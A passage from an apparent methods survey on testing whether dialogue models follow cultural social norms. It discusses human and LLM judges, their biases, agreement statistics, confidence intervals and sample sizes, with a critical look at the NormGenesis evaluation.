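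The test also needs a way to screen out careless judges. Li, Weston and Roller first had judges compare a human conversation with one involving a weak chatbot, and discarded the answers of anyone who did not prefer the human one. Finch and colleagues had people practise on three conversations, showed them where they differed from the researchers' answers, and admitted only those who made few mistakes on the third. Finch and colleagues' method makes sense for clear cases, such as whether a reply is understandable. With a disputed norm, it would train judges to share the researchers' opinion and exclude those who don't. A safer check is to include a continuation taken from a different opening, which any attentive reader should reject whatever their views on manners.

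### Disagreement within a culture

In *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar recruited three unpaid volunteers from Nigeria and three from India to relabel 1,095 English dialogues as safe or unsafe. The dialogues, each made up of a user's message and a chatbot's response, came from DiaSafety, a collection already labelled by Western raters. The volunteers lived in their home country or had left it within the past five years. They practised on sample dialogues, then labelled about 100 a day and gave a short reason for every label.

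All six volunteers agreed with the original label on only 32.6% of the dialogues. Unanimity among seven labels can be this rare even when the judges mostly agree. If seven judges each independently gave the usual answer 85% of the time, they would all give it on about 32% of dialogues (0.85⁷).

Volunteers from the same country also disagreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.42 among the three Indians, 0.19 among the three Nigerians, and 0.32 among all six, so the Nigerians agreed less with each other than the mixed group did. With only three people per country, one person with unusual views could produce this result, but it is a reason not to treat any one volunteer as representative of a culture.

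The contrast with the Western labels is larger. The original labels marked 46% of the dialogues as unsafe, while the new combined labels marked 88%. For dialogues with biased opinions, the share rose from 44% to 99%. Culture does not explain the whole difference, because automatic classifiers produced the original labels in two of the five categories, which contain about half of the dialogues.

The volunteers' reasons help explain the disagreement. They often labelled a response unsafe because the chatbot had failed to object to a user's offensive message, even when its own words were inoffensive. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people in some cultures think better of someone who addresses bad behaviour than of someone who tactfully ignores it. If so, two people could understand a response the same way and still label it differently, and their labels would reveal a difference in norms about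 what a decent speaker should do.

If two of three Chinese judges prefer a reply that accepts a compliment and the third prefers a modest one, the split may describe current practice better than a unanimous verdict would. But some disagreement comes from carelessness, which researchers can check for by showing judges some pairs again later with the order reversed. A judge who makes the same unusual choice twice, for the same reason, probably means it. Ajayi and colleagues repeated some questions in their practice round to check for consistency.

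### Majority votes

With several votes per pair, researchers can count every vote or only the majority's choice. Majority votes help correct mistakes. If three judges agree about a pair but each independently clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 3% of the time. Majority votes also give a single answer per pair, which is easy to compare with an LLM judge's.

Where people hold different views, though, a majority vote makes a moderate preference look stronger. Suppose each of three judges has an independent 68% chance of choosing the fine-tuned model on every pair. The majority then chooses it 76% of the time:

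0.68³ + 3 × 0.68² × 0.32 ≈ 0.76

A majority can also hide a consistent minority. If three judges under 30 always prefer one model and two judges over 60 always prefer the other, the first model wins 60% of the votes and 100% of the majority decisions.

The rule for even splits also matters. Ajayi and colleagues labelled a dialogue unsafe if at least three of the six volunteers did, so a 3–3 split counted as unsafe. That is defensible when missing a harmful response is worse than a false alarm, but an A/B test has no reason to count a tie as a win for either model. Hong and colleagues had four Korean and two Chinese judges, so votes could have split evenly in both languages if every judge rated every pair. They do not say how they combined the votes.

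The number of votes needed per pair depends on what the researchers want to measure. One vote per pair works well for estimating an average preference. Li, Weston and Roller showed each pair of conversations only once because a greater variety of pairs made their results more repeatable. Measuring disagreement takes more votes on the same pair. For *HEART*, 15 people judged each pair, enough to tell a 14–1 result from a 9–6 one. A norm test could measure both by collecting one vote on most pairs and 15 on a smaller set that includes the disputed norms.

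Whichever rule they use, researchers should publish the individual votes and reasons, with each judge's age group and region. Readers could then check, for example, whether the Korean judges who preferred the untuned model's short apologies were mostly older or were reacting to a few overlong continuations.

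## Using a language model as the judge

Many researchers have a language model judge some or all of their A/B comparisons, because it is much faster and cheaper than recruiting native speakers. A model judge is useful only if its choices match those of people who know the culture. Its choices can depend on things unrelated to manners, such as which continuation comes first.

### Setting up the judge

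For each pair, a program fills in a template with the opening, the two continuations labelled A and B, the question, and the required answer format. It sends the text to the judge, reads the letter returned, and looks up which model wrote that continuation. Researchers usually set the temperature to zero so that the judge gives much the same answer every time. The template can also include a description of the culture, the relevant norm, the option of a tie, or an instruction to give a reason before choosing. NormGenesis named no culture in its template and asked the judge only for a letter.

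Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini score 7,305 conversations on six scales for *CultureConverse*. This took 43,830 requests and 52 minutes, and cost about 145 US dollars, or a third of a cent per request. At that price, judging 100 openings in both orders for each of the eleven NormGenesis comparisons would cost about seven dollars, enough to pay an annotator for roughly half an hour at the rate Tan and colleagues paid in Singapore.

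The best-known early evidence for the method is in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers with people's. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The answers were in English, and few of the questions were about manners. Zheng and colleagues also described three biases in language-model judges, related to the order of the answers, their length, and who wrote them.

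### The order of the answers

To measure the effect of order, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed GPT-4 the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 chose the same answer both times for 65% of the pairs, whichever answer came first for 30%, and whichever came second for 5%.

A bias of this size could produce a result like those in the NormGenesis test. Suppose two models are equally good and the NormGenesis continuation is always A. It wins the 30% of pairs in which the judge picks whatever comes first, plus half of the 65% that the judge decides consistently:

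0.30 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.625

This 62.5% is close to what NormGenesis averaged against SODA in English. GPT-4o may be less sensitive to order than GPT-4 was, but Hong and colleagues don't say how they ordered the continuations, so readers can't rule out order as an explanation.

The problem grows with the number of answers being compared. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) cites a 2024 study by Devine in which GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt five times, with the answers shuffled each time. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked answers kept their rank in all five trials. That is far more than chance would produce, but relying on any one of those rankings would be unwise.

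The remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, counting a win only if the same continuation wins both times and a tie otherwise. Randomising the order also keeps the bias from favouring either model on average, but it doesn't show what share of choices depended on the order. Researchers should report that share, because a preference rate of 51% means little if the judge's choice changed with the order on a third of the pairs.

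### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models prefer longer answers, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They lengthened each answer by adding a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in only two (8.7%). All three models are long obsolete, but the gap between them shows that researchers need to test the judge they plan to use.

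Padding may be harder to recognise in a conversation than in a list. A judge could mistake the long endings of the NormGenesis dialogues for warmth. To test this, researchers could add another exchange of thanks to continuations that native speakers like and check whether the judge prefers the longer version when native speakers don't.

When the answers are fixed in advance, people can edit them to the same length. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, did this for a multiple-choice test after noticing that the correct reply was sometimes clearly longer than the wrong ones. Editing continuations in an A/B test would change the very text under comparison, so there it is better to adjust for length afterwards:

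log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · d

Here p is the probability that the judge picks the fine-tuned model's continuation, d is the number of extra words in it, and b measures how strongly the choice depends on length. When d is zero, only a remains, so a measures the preference between continuations of equal length. In an invented example, the fine-tuned model wins 65% of the time, its continuations are always 50 words longer, and an earlier test with padded texts gave a b of 0.01. At equal length, the log-odds fall from 0.62 to 0.12, so the judge would pick the fine-tuned model 53% of the time.

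This adjustment can remove too much, because a norm may require a fuller apology and the formula discounts that extra length as it would padding. Researchers should report the preference rate with and without the adjustment, and have native speakers review pairs in which the longer continuation won.

### Preference for related models

Zheng and colleagues also compared the win rates that judges gave their own answers with the win rates people gave those answers. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The data were too limited to draw a firm conclusion. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) later found signs of the same bias in a GPT judge in a comparison of 30 models in ten Indian languages.

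A milder version of this bias could affect the NormGenesis results. GPT-4o was the judge, and the models it preferred were trained on dialogues written by GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released as GPT-4o's successor. If GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 phrase things similarly, GPT-4o might favour any model that imitates GPT-4.1, regardless of how well that model follows social norms. This concern is greatest for the main English test, where no people checked the judge's choices.

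The results may still be right. GPT-4o never judged its own writing, and OpenAI models also wrote NormDial and SODA, so a general preference for OpenAI's style would have helped all three training sets. A strong preference for GPT-4.1's style should have shown up in every comparison, yet the NormGenesis version of Qwen-2.5-14B beat the NormDial version only 51% of the time in English. In Chinese, GPT-4o also favoured the NormGenesis version of GPT-4o-mini slightly less than the native speakers' choices would imply. This check is weak because there were only two Chinese judges, but it gives no sign that GPT-4o exaggerated the advantage.

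The simplest remedy is to have models from other companies judge the same pairs. If a Claude or Gemini judge also preferred the NormGenesis continuations, similarity between OpenAI's models would be an unlikely explanation. Different judges can still all favor fluent, machine-written prose, so their agreement would still need to be checked against human judgments.

### The wording of the prompt

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested nine ways of prompting four judges in 27 languages. Some prompts gave examples of good and bad texts, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and others assigned the judge a role, such as an expert in the language. The judges gave 1.07 million scores, from 1 to 5, to translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to mathematics problems.

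The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of prompt only 1.2%. A further 5.6% came from particular combinations of judge and prompt, so a prompt that raised one judge's scores could lower another's. Translating the instructions into the language of the text was the clearest example. The table shows how this changed the average score and how closely each judge's scores matched human scores on translations involving African languages. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

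| Judge | Change in average score with translated instructions | Match with people, English instructions | Match with people, translated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.83 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.32 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Translated instructions brought three of the judges slightly closer to human scores but made Aya much worse. Aya's average score for Yoruba texts fell by 2.16 points. Gemma's large rise is partly due to its low starting point, as it scored far lower than the other judges with the plainest English prompt. Native speakers checked only some of the translated prompts, so bad translations may explain part of the differences.

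Most of the texts were human-written reference answers, which deserve high scores, so the prompts had little room to make a difference. The languages did not include Chinese or Korean, and scoring one text is a different task from choosing between two. Still, we can't assume that a Korean prompt suits a Korean test. The language of the instructions hardly mattered for one newer judge, GPT-5 mini. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) translated its instructions into Estonian, and its scores changed by less than 0.05.

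Researchers can use a pilot to settle the wording of the question they give the judge. They write several versions, run them on pairs that native speakers have already judged, and keep the version whose answers best match the native speakers' judgments. They then use it unchanged on new pairs. Trying several wordings on the final test would let them pick the one that gives their own model the best results.

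### Agreement with people in Indian languages

Watts and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons of LLM judges with human judges in languages other than English, using 90,000 human judgements and 30,000 by a GPT-4 model. Agreement between the LLM judge and people, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.49 when they chose between two answers and 0.31 when they scored single answers, which is a good reason to use pairwise choice in a norm test. In the pairwise test, agreement was very low for Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, and in scoring it was lowest for Bengali and Odia. Doğruöz and colleagues, who collected these figures, report that the LLM judge also agreed less with people about answers that involved cultural detail.

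The judge and the people nevertheless ranked the models similarly. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs they ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders, was 0.76. If there were no ties, they ranked 88% of the pairs in the same order.

Rankings can agree better than single choices because many of a judge's mistakes cancel out over hundreds of questions, although a bias that always favours the same model does not. The 30 models also differed widely in ability, which made them easier to rank. Two fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen model are much closer in ability, so a judge is more likely to put them in the wrong order.

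Despite this evidence, some researchers do not check the judge's accuracy in the languages where checking is most needed. Doğruöz and colleagues examined 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual settings or for languages with few digital resources. In eight, the researchers did not compare the judge's output with human judgments or known correct answers. In another, they built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English.

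### Consistency between languages

In *How Reliable Is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Fu and Liu gave five judges the same content in different languages and measured how consistent each judge's verdicts were across languages. The average Fleiss' kappa over 25 languages was about 0.3, which is not comparable to the 0.31 for Indian languages because that figure measures something else. Fu and Liu used no human ratings, so a judge could be perfectly consistent and still be wrong in every language. Consistency was worst in languages with few resources, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

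The low figure may be partly due to kappa itself. Fu and Liu had the judges score reference answers. Mehrabi and colleagues, who mostly did the same, found that kappa fell towards zero on such texts even when most scores matched. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and two sets of scores that each contain 95% fives will match about 90% of the time by chance alone.

A judge's inconsistency between languages matters most when researchers compare preference rates across languages. NormGenesis did better against NormDial in Chinese than in English, possibly in part because GPT-4o applied different standards in the two languages. Comparing two models within one language is safer because any extra strictness in that language applies to both models.

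Chung and Freienthal tested whether a judge ranks models in the same order in different languages. Six models wrote customer-service dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from identical settings, such as the industry and the customer's problem. GPT-5 mini scored 100 dialogues from each model in each language. For grammar, readability and fluency, the rankings were similar in all three languages, with a rank correlation (tau) of at least 0.70. For coherence (whether the conversation makes sense as a whole), tau was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that judgements about whole conversations do not carry over reliably between languages.

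That would be worrying for a norm test, which also depends on judging whole conversations. But the average coherence scores they publish do not fit this conclusion:

| Model that wrote the dialogues | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
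| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The models rank in almost the same order in every language. The only swaps are between the top two, which are practically tied, and between the bottom two. Ranking the models by these averages gives a tau of 0.8 to 0.9 for each pair of languages. Chung and Freienthal do not explain the difference, so the study is weak evidence of a breakdown until someone recalculates the rankings from the data they released.

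Three native speakers of Estonian judged 100 of the study's dialogues. They found most coherent but complained that the tone was too formal and that some phrases seemed translated from English. One compared the language to that of an intermediate learner. A judge in a norm test needs to detect such problems, because an overly formal reply to a friend is a social mistake as well as a stylistic one.

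### The CultureConverse check

The most favourable evidence comes from Tan and colleagues. In their tests, GPT-5 mini plays a user who asks for help with a situation involving local customs, such as a Malaysian Chinese father arranging a tea ceremony at a hotel. An assistant replies over several turns, and GPT-5 mini then scores the conversation. To check these scores, 42 annotators matched to ten regions of East and Southeast Asia rated 1,250 conversations on the same six five-point scales. Three scales covered how realistic the conversation was, and the other three covered the assistant's helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which included respect for taboos. Each conversation received three human ratings per scale.

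GPT-5 mini's score was within one point of the annotators' average in 90.1% of cases, while two annotators were within one point of each other in 87.5%.

Agreement within one point is a lenient measure on a five-point scale. Two people scoring at random would agree this closely 52% of the time, since 13 of the 25 possible pairs of scores are within one point. A judge that gave every conversation a 4 would be within one point of any human average from 3 to 5, and most of these conversations probably scored in that range. The measure is also a poor test of whether a judge can pick the better of two texts. If people give one reply a 4 and another a 3, and the judge gives them a 3 and a 4, both scores count as agreement even though the judge picked the wrong reply. Fine-tuning on CultureConverse dialogues changed average scores by less than a tenth of a point, so differences that matter can be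 far smaller than the errors that count as agreement.

The comparison also favours the judge, because an average of three ratings contains less random error than a single rating. If all raters, including the judge, make independent errors of the same typical size, the judge's average distance from the mean of three people should be √(2/3), or 82%, of the average distance between two people. The table compares this fairer standard with the distances that Tan and colleagues report, in points on the five-point scale.

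| Region | Between two annotators | Expected for one more annotator | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| China | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| South Korea | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Vietnam | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Overall, GPT-5 mini did about as well as one more annotator would have, which is a good result for a judge that costs a third of a cent per score. It did better than another annotator would have in China, slightly worse in South Korea and much worse in Vietnam, where the annotators agreed closely with each other and it scored well below them.

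GPT-5 mini was judging its own work, since it had also written the assistant's replies in these conversations. Its scores were 0.13 points below people's on average, so it was not lenient overall, but they were 0.17 points above people's on harmlessness, the scale closest to social norms. In the main test, where 18 models played the assistant, it gave itself the highest average score for assistance, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4. That score could be biased or fair, and using a judge from another company would help show which.

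The result does not extend to LLM judges in general. GPT-5 mini was the best of the eleven that Tan and colleagues tried. The runner-up, Qwen 3.6 Flash, was within one point of the annotators' average in 83.0% of cases. The rates for GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.20 were 65.6% and 45.0%, mainly because they scored much more strictly than people. GPT-5 mini's prompts also gave more context than GPT-4o's did in the NormGenesis test, describing the user's background and, for harmlessness, listing the taboos that applied. An A/B test could copy this by naming the culture, the relationship between the speakers and the relevant norm in the judge's prompt.

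### Judging an unfamiliar culture

A judge can understand the language of a text and still not know how the people in it should behave. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, tested this with 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes in five African communities. The stories were in English, or in Portuguese for the Xichangana community in Mozambique, so the judges did not have to read an unfamiliar language. Nineteen community members and five LLM judges rated how well the stories fit the communities' cultures, on a scale from 0 to 100.

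| Community | Correlation between judges and community members |
|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.26 to 0.40 |

For the AmaXhosa stories, no judge's scores correlated significantly with community members' ratings after correction for the number of tests. The judges also gave the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points more than community members, who rated them 24.5 on average. Members objected to a man wearing a hat at a medical appointment, which they considered disrespectful, and to verb forms typical of Brazilian Portuguese. Their ratings were all so low that they varied little, which may partly explain the weak correlation but does not explain the judges' inflated scores.

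In the NormGenesis pilot, GPT-4o also rated the unrefined Malay texts almost one point higher than people did on a five-point scale. Inflated scores don't bias an A/B test if the judge inflates both models' scores equally. But a judge that doesn't detect that wearing a hat to an appointment is disrespectful will also fail to prefer the continuation in which the man takes it off. Researchers can test for such failures by writing pairs of texts that differ only in whether they follow a particular norm, having native speakers confirm which version is right, and checking whether the judge picks it. In a Korean pair, the employee might address the company president correctly in one version and a little too casually in the other.

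## Comparing human and LLM verdicts, with margins of error

Another 100 openings would give a somewhat different preference rate, so every rate needs a margin of error. Humans and an LLM judge can reach nearly the same rate while choosing differently on many openings, so similar rates alone don't show that they agree. The calculations below assume that each NormGenesis rate comes from 100 comparisons, although Hong and colleagues give that number only for the ProsocialDialog test.

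### The margin of error of a preference rate

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The true rate here is the share of comparisons the model would win over all openings of the same kind. The textbook formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for tests of language models, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

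where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of comparisons. It works well for large samples but badly for small or lopsided ones. If a model won 20 comparisons out of 20, the margin of error would be zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a rate of 88% from 30 cases, where the textbook interval runs up to 99.6%.

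The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error worked out from the possible true rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) derives its two ends, which can be written with z = 1.96 as

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 20 wins out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many methods on simulated and real results and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no data with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo advises against bootstrapping (resampling the data many times) at that size because its intervals were usually too narrow.

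| NormGenesis result | Rate | 95% Wilson interval if n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B against its NormDial version, English | 51% | 41% to 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B against its NormDial version, English | 56% | 46% to 65% |
| LLaMA-3-8B against its SODA version, English | 59% | 49% to 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini against its NormDial version, English | 65% | 55% to 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini against the untuned model, Korean (human judges) | 68% | 58% to 76% |
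| GPT-4o-mini against its NormDial version, ProsocialDialog (human judges) | 82% | 73% to 88% |

The first three intervals include 50%, so those results are compatible with no difference between the models. The intervals depend heavily on the assumed number of comparisons. If the Korean 68% came from 17 wins out of 25, its interval would be 48% to 83%. With 400 comparisons, it would be 63% to 72%. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many openings.

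Looking at eleven LLM-judged rates together raises the risk of a false result. If the eleven intervals were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one missed its true rate (1 − 0.95¹¹). The Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends, widens all the intervals so that this chance falls to 5%. With the wider intervals, all three Chinese rates would still be clearly above 50%, but only three of the eight English rates would be.

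The difference between two rates has a larger margin of error than either rate. For two separate samples, Miller calculates the standard error of the difference by adding the squares of the two standard errors and taking the square root. Qwen-2.5-32B's rate is 79% in Chinese and 56% in English. This 23-point difference has a margin of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. LLaMA-3-8B's rates of 65% against NormDial and 59% against SODA differ by 6 points, with a similar margin, so the difference is too small to tell which training set was harder to beat. If both comparisons used the same openings, analysing the results opening by opening could narrow the margin.

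### How many comparisons a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To detect a true preference rate p with that power, at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

| True preference rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
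| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

A test with 100 comparisons would detect a true rate of 55% less than one time in five. The observed rate would have to reach 60% to be significant, so any significant result would make the five-point advantage look at least twice as large as it is. Such tests are common in language research. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites a 2020 study by Card and colleagues which found that test sets of standard size were too small to reliably detect many of the effects that papers report as significant.

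Selecting openings that involve a norm can save far more work than adding judges. In the earlier example, only one opening in five involved a norm, so the fine-tuned model's 80% on those openings came to only 56% overall, which takes about 540 comparisons to detect. If the researchers used only the openings that involve a norm, about 20 comparisons would be enough to detect the 80%, though measuring it precisely would take more.

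### Several votes on one opening

Four judges who each vote on 100 openings cast 400 votes, but these votes hold less information than votes on 400 different openings. If one continuation contains an obvious blunder, all four judges will probably reject it, and the last three votes add little to the first. An approximate correction is

effective number of votes = total votes ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where m is the number of votes per opening and r the correlation between votes on the same opening. If r is 0.5, the 400 votes are worth 160. The interval around a rate of 68% is then 60% to 75%, whereas treating every vote as independent would give 63% to 72%.

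Miller calculates the correction from the data, using clustered standard errors. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the uncorrected one. On MGSM, which repeats the same 250 mathematics questions in different languages, it was nearly twice the uncorrected one. A norm test with one set of openings translated into English, Chinese and Korean would need the same correction before anyone pooled the results.

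Having each model write several continuations of the same opening also helps less than adding openings. Miller works through a case that fits an A/B test in which one model's chance of winning is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the openings. In that case, two pairs of continuations for each of 100 openings give as much information as one pair for each of 150 openings. However many pairs the models write, the 100 openings never give more information than 300 openings with one pair each.

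Votes by the same judge are also correlated. With only two Chinese judges, an interval based on the number of openings estimates how those two people would vote on other openings. It leaves out how much Chinese speakers differ from each other, and two people are too few to estimate that.

### Agreement on each opening

Suppose people prefer the NormGenesis continuation to the NormDial one on 77 of 100 openings, and an LLM judge prefers it on 75. With these totals, they could agree on as many as 98 openings (75 for NormGenesis and 23 for NormDial), or as few as 52 if all 25 of the judge's votes for NormDial are on openings where people chose NormGenesis.

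To find out where the truth lies, researchers have to match the two sets of choices opening by opening. In this invented example, people and the judge agree on 78 openings:

| | Judge picks NormGenesis | Judge picks NormDial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pick NormGenesis | 65 | 12 | 77 |
| People pick NormDial | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Much of that agreement would arise by chance, since both usually pick NormGenesis. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

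κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If people and the LLM chose independently at their overall rates, they would agree on 0.77 × 0.75 + 0.23 × 0.25 = 63.5% of openings. They actually agreed on 78%, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.635) ÷ (1 − 0.635), or 0.40. A judge that always answered "NormGenesis" would agree with people on 77% of openings, but its kappa would be 0.

Agreement between people is a useful baseline for an LLM judge's agreement with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of LLM judges that score the accuracy of answers, compares each judge's kappa with the 0.80 that human annotators reached among themselves. A judge's kappa of 0.40 would look poor against 0.80, but quite good if two native speakers of Chinese reached only 0.45 on the same openings.

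Hong and colleagues write that native speakers' choices in their preference tests closely matched the LLM judge's. This is true of the totals, but they don't say on how many openings the choices were the same, or whether people and the judge saw the same openings.

People chose among three Chinese continuations (77% NormGenesis, 18% NormDial, 5% untuned), while the LLM judge chose between two, so even the Chinese totals aren't directly comparable. The earlier figure of 81% for NormGenesis against NormDial assumes that, without the untuned model, the 5% who picked it would have split in the same proportion as everyone else. If we assume only that removing the untuned model wouldn't change anyone's preference between the other two, NormGenesis's share could range from 77%, if all of the 5% preferred NormDial, to 82%, if they all preferred NormGenesis. The LLM judge's 75% is close to both figures.

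By the same reasoning, the win over the untuned model is less certain. The 18% who picked NormDial didn't say which of the other two they preferred, so NormGenesis could beat the untuned model anywhere from 77% to 95% of the time. Dividing their votes proportionally gives 94%, which is near the top of that range.

### How a wide range of quality raises agreement

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea behind kappa to any number of judges, to missing votes and to rating scales, where a 4 and a 5 are closer than a 1 and a 5:

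α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For ratings, disagreement is usually the average squared difference between two scores. Observed disagreement is calculated from scores for the same dialogue, and expected disagreement from scores drawn at random from the whole set. A set with both very good and very bad dialogues has a large expected disagreement, which raises alpha.

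Suppose two judges each toss a coin to decide whether to give a polite dialogue a 4 or a 5. Observed and expected disagreement are both 0.5, so alpha is 0. If we add an equal number of rude dialogues, which each judge scores 1 or 2 by coin toss, observed disagreement stays at 0.5 but expected disagreement rises to 5, so alpha rises to 0.90. The correlation between the judges' scores also rises from 0 to 0.90. The judges can tell rude dialogues from polite ones, but their scores don't show which of two polite dialogues is better, which is often what an A/B test is meant to find out.

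Such a mixture may have raised the alphas that Hong and colleagues report, 0.81 for Korean and 0.72 for Chinese, since their raters scored adherence, violation and V2R dialogues. With a panel of two, alpha also reflects those two people more than native speakers in general. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows how much one rater can affect agreement. Three examiners marked the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.75 for one pair and only 0.38 and 0.29 for the two pairs that included the third examiner.

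### The NormGenesis correlations between people and GPT-4o

Hong and colleagues also had people and GPT-4o rate the NormGenesis dialogues themselves. They report correlations between the human and GPT-4o scores of 0.928 in Korean and 0.945 in Chinese, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise in exact step. They conclude that their automatic evaluation is reliable.

These correlations appear to be calculated from average scores rather than from individual dialogues. For each language, the paper gives 18 average scores from people and 18 from GPT-4o, one for each combination of three dialogue types and six qualities. Correlating these published averages gives 0.95 in both languages, close to the reported figures. The table shows some of the averages.

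| Quality and dialogue type | Korean: GPT-4o | Korean: people | Chinese: GPT-4o | Chinese: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm fit, adherence | 4.71 | 4.50 | 4.98 | 4.75 |
| Norm fit, V2R | 3.82 | 4.38 | 3.53 | 4.50 |
| Norm fit, violation | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| Naturalness, adherence | 5.00 | 4.25 | 4.43 | 4.63 |

GPT-4.1 wrote the violation dialogues to break norms, so any judge that notices rudeness will score them far below the others on norm fit. A few such low averages produce most of the correlation. Among the six averages for adherence dialogues, the correlation is only 0.15 in Korean and 0.11 in Chinese. Neither these low correlations, which come from six averages all near the top of the scale, nor the high overall ones can show how well GPT-4o judges polite dialogue. This matters for the main preference test, which compared models trained only on polite dialogues.

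Averages also hide disagreement about single items. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a group of LLM judges rated 300 responses for traits such as deference and guardedness. The correlation between human and LLM ratings of single responses ranged from 0.14 for deference, the trait closest to social norms, to 0.60 for guardedness. It rose substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each of the 25 models. Even the lower correlations may overstate agreement, because the researchers chose the 300 responses to cover a wide range of scores.

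Translation shows the same gap. Doğruöz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues in which LLM judges agreed with human scores 83% to 88% of the time on which of two translation systems was better, and 51% to 55% of the time on single passages. A judge like this could be adequate for ranking very different models but useless for finding the conversations in which a model broke a norm.

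In Chinese, GPT-4o and the human raters differed most on the norm fit of V2R dialogues, which GPT-4o scored 3.53 and people 4.50. The scale probably explains much of the gap. On it, 1 means fully violated, 2 partially violated, 3 "violation then resolved", 4 partial adherence and 5 full adherence. A V2R dialogue should therefore get a 3 however well the speaker repairs the damage, and GPT-4o came closer to that than people did. The human raters may have scored how well the speakers behaved by the end. If so, they and GPT-4o were rating different things, and the gap isn't evidence that GPT-4o misjudged Chinese manners. It would be better to rate separately whether anyone broke the norm and how well they repaired it.

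A correlation can also miss a constant difference. *BenGER* (2026), which tests language models on German law, points out that a judge that is always stricter than people can still correlate highly with them. Researchers who need the scores themselves should therefore also report the average difference between human and LLM scores.

The human averages are probably imprecise too. They are all multiples of an eighth, so each may come from only eight ratings, despite the reported sample of 100 dialogues per type. If so, and if the ratings typically vary by 0.7 points, the 95% margin is about 0.6 points in either direction. The Chinese gap on V2R dialogues is larger than that, but Korean raters scored V2R dialogues only half a point above adherence dialogues for consistency (5.0 against 4.5), which is within the margin.

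### Correcting an LLM judge's rate with human votes

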